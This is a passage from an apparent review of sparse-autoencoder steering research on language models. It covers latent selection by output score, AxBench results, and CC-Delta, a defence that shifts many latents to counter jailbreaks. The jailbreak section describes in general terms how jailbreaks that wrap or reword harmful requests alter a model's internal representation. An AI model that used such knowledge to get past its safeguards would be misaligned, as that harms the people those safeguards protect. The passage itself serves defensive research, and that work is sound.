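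The number of misses is doubtful too. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as recognised if the reply contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". With a broader list of phrases, the recognition rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, so roughly half of the original misses were probably adequate answers in different words.

An edit that didn't use latents had some effect. The researchers took the average activation on recognised hazards, subtracted the average on missed ones, and added the resulting direction at layer 23. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses and disrupted 4 of the 65 successes. Because this edit differed from the SAE clamp in layer, direction and strength, we can't tell which difference explains its effect.

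### Choosing latents by what they do

A latent can have an accurate label and still be a poor choice for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* describes a Gemma 2 latent that responds to the word "primary". A large increase in its activation made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Increasing the activation of a latent for hair made the model write about hair. Both edits added to the latent's activation whether or not it was firing, so the difference came from how the decoder directions affected later layers.

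The researchers used this difference to choose latents. They pushed each latent once on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the words that the latent's decoder promotes. They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with the latents that scored above a threshold. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, combines scores for whether the reply contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instructions:

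| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, results published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With selection, SAE steering beat the simple method of adding a difference between averages, and at layer 31 it also beat ReFT-r1, but prompting remained far better. Part of the improvement over the published results appeared in the researchers' own rerun, before they selected anything, so the rerun is the fairest baseline for measuring the benefit of selection. Compared with the rerun, the score rose by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

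Even this probably overstates the benefit for someone who needs to steer a particular concept. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so removing a latent with a low output score seems to remove its concept from the SAE's average, while the other methods' scores still cover all the concepts, including those for which the SAE had no useful latent.

These results are strong evidence that poor choices of latent explain some failures of SAE steering. They provide little evidence about absorption, because the edit applies to every token and is meant to introduce a concept rather than remove one. A latent with a high output score could still be inactive on many of the cases that matter when removing a concept.

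### Shifting many latents against jailbreaks

The most successful edit for safety used many latents, whether or not they fired. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tested CC-Delta on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The method starts with pairs of prompts, a harmful request alone and the same request inside a jailbreak. For each latent, it compares the average activation on the words of the request in the two prompts. This comparison shows how the jailbreak changes the model's representation of the request, without relying on labels.

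The method keeps latents that change consistently across pairs and shifts each one back by its average change. If $S$ is the set of selected latents, $\Delta_i$ is latent $i$'s average activation on the request alone minus its average on the same words inside the jailbreak, and $\alpha$ is the strength, the edited residual stream is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

The sum is the same for every token, so the edit adds one fixed vector. Assogba and colleagues point out that a deployed model wouldn't need to run the SAE. The edit adds the same amount even if a jailbreak has suppressed a harm latent or another latent has absorbed the concept on a particular request.

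CC-Delta selected latents using five kinds of jailbreak that wrap a request in other text, and was then tested on those and seven unfamiliar kinds, most of which reword the request. The main comparison was with contrastive activation addition, which also adds a fixed vector at the same layer but builds it from average activations without an SAE. CC-Delta balanced safety and general ability better on all four models, and the advantage held on the unfamiliar attacks. Across MMLU, instruction-following and fluency, it preserved performance better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

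CC-Delta and contrastive activation addition both ignore whether latents fire, so firing can't explain CC-Delta's advantage. The most likely explanation is that CC-Delta selects latents, which discards parts of the average difference that have little to do with jailbreaks. Ablations support this, since selecting latents improved safety and reduced the damage to other abilities.

The method is less likely to work by finding the narrow children of a broad harm latent. It ranks latents by their median change across all pairs, divided by how much the change varies. A latent that changes in fewer than half of the pairs has a median of zero, so a child that matters only for requests about nerve agents, for example, would rank at the bottom. The ranking favours latents that respond to jailbreaks on many subjects. Absorbed cases benefit because the vector is applied to them too.

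Effective defence often took tens to hundreds of latents, possibly because smaller sets miss some cases. Each added latent also changes the length and direction of the steering vector. A larger set could therefore work better because it steers more strongly, or because its direction is closer to the one that later layers use, even if both sets covered exactly the same tokens.
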